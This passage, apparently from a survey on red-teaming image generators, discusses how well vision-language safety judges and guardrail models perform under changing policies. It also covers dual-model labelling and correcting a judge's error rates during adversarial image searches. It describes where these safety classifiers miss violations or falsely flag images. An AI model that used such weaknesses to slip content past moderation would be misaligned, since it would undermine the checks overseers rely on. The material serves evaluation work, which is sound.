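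Larger vision-language models are more capable, but their accuracy depends on the policy they have to apply. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested image judges under five different safety policies. Depending on the policy, a seven-billion-parameter LlavaGuard scored from 17 to 66, and Llama Guard from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model of similar size to LlavaGuard, scored 49 overall, higher than either.

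*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, found a similar weakness in moderating conversations that can include images. When the rules changed from case to case, the general model Qwen3-VL-8B was right 65% of the time. A model the team trained to check each rule in turn was right 74% of the time. A red team that uses its own definition of harm shouldn't assume that a judge's benchmark score still applies.

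*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (September 2026) is the newest comparison here. It tested eight large models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on real cases from food safety, construction, advertising and online platforms. Gemini models found the largest share of violations in all four areas. The other models were competitive on construction but missed substantially more violations in platform content, the area closest to image red-teaming.

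Requiring two strong models to agree can make labels more reliable. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o label images separately and discarded any image on which the models disagreed. People judged 94.3% of 4,500 items correct, though these came from the full dataset, which also includes text requests and responses about the images. Discarding disputed images suits a training set, which can do without the difficult cases, but a red team that did so might lose many of the images it was looking for.

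People also compared pairs of items to check the dataset's five risk levels. When the items were one level apart, people judged the higher-level item riskier 61.8% of the time, called it a tie 22.4% of the time and otherwise chose the lower-level item. When the items were at least two levels apart, people agreed with the dataset 80.2% of the time. Small changes in a harm score may therefore be unreliable for pipelines that learn from them, as AdvPIE does when it compares its last two images.

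If a tester knows a judge's error rates, the earlier formula can be turned around to estimate the true share of unsafe images:

$$
r = \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}
$$

But the tester has to measure the judge's error rates on the search's own images. In the search for rain, a judge might wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary dry pictures, because few of them contain sprinklers. Once the writer has settled on sprinklers, the judge wrongly flags nearly all the resulting pictures, and a correction based on the 1% would change almost nothing. The tester would have to show people a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged images from each run.
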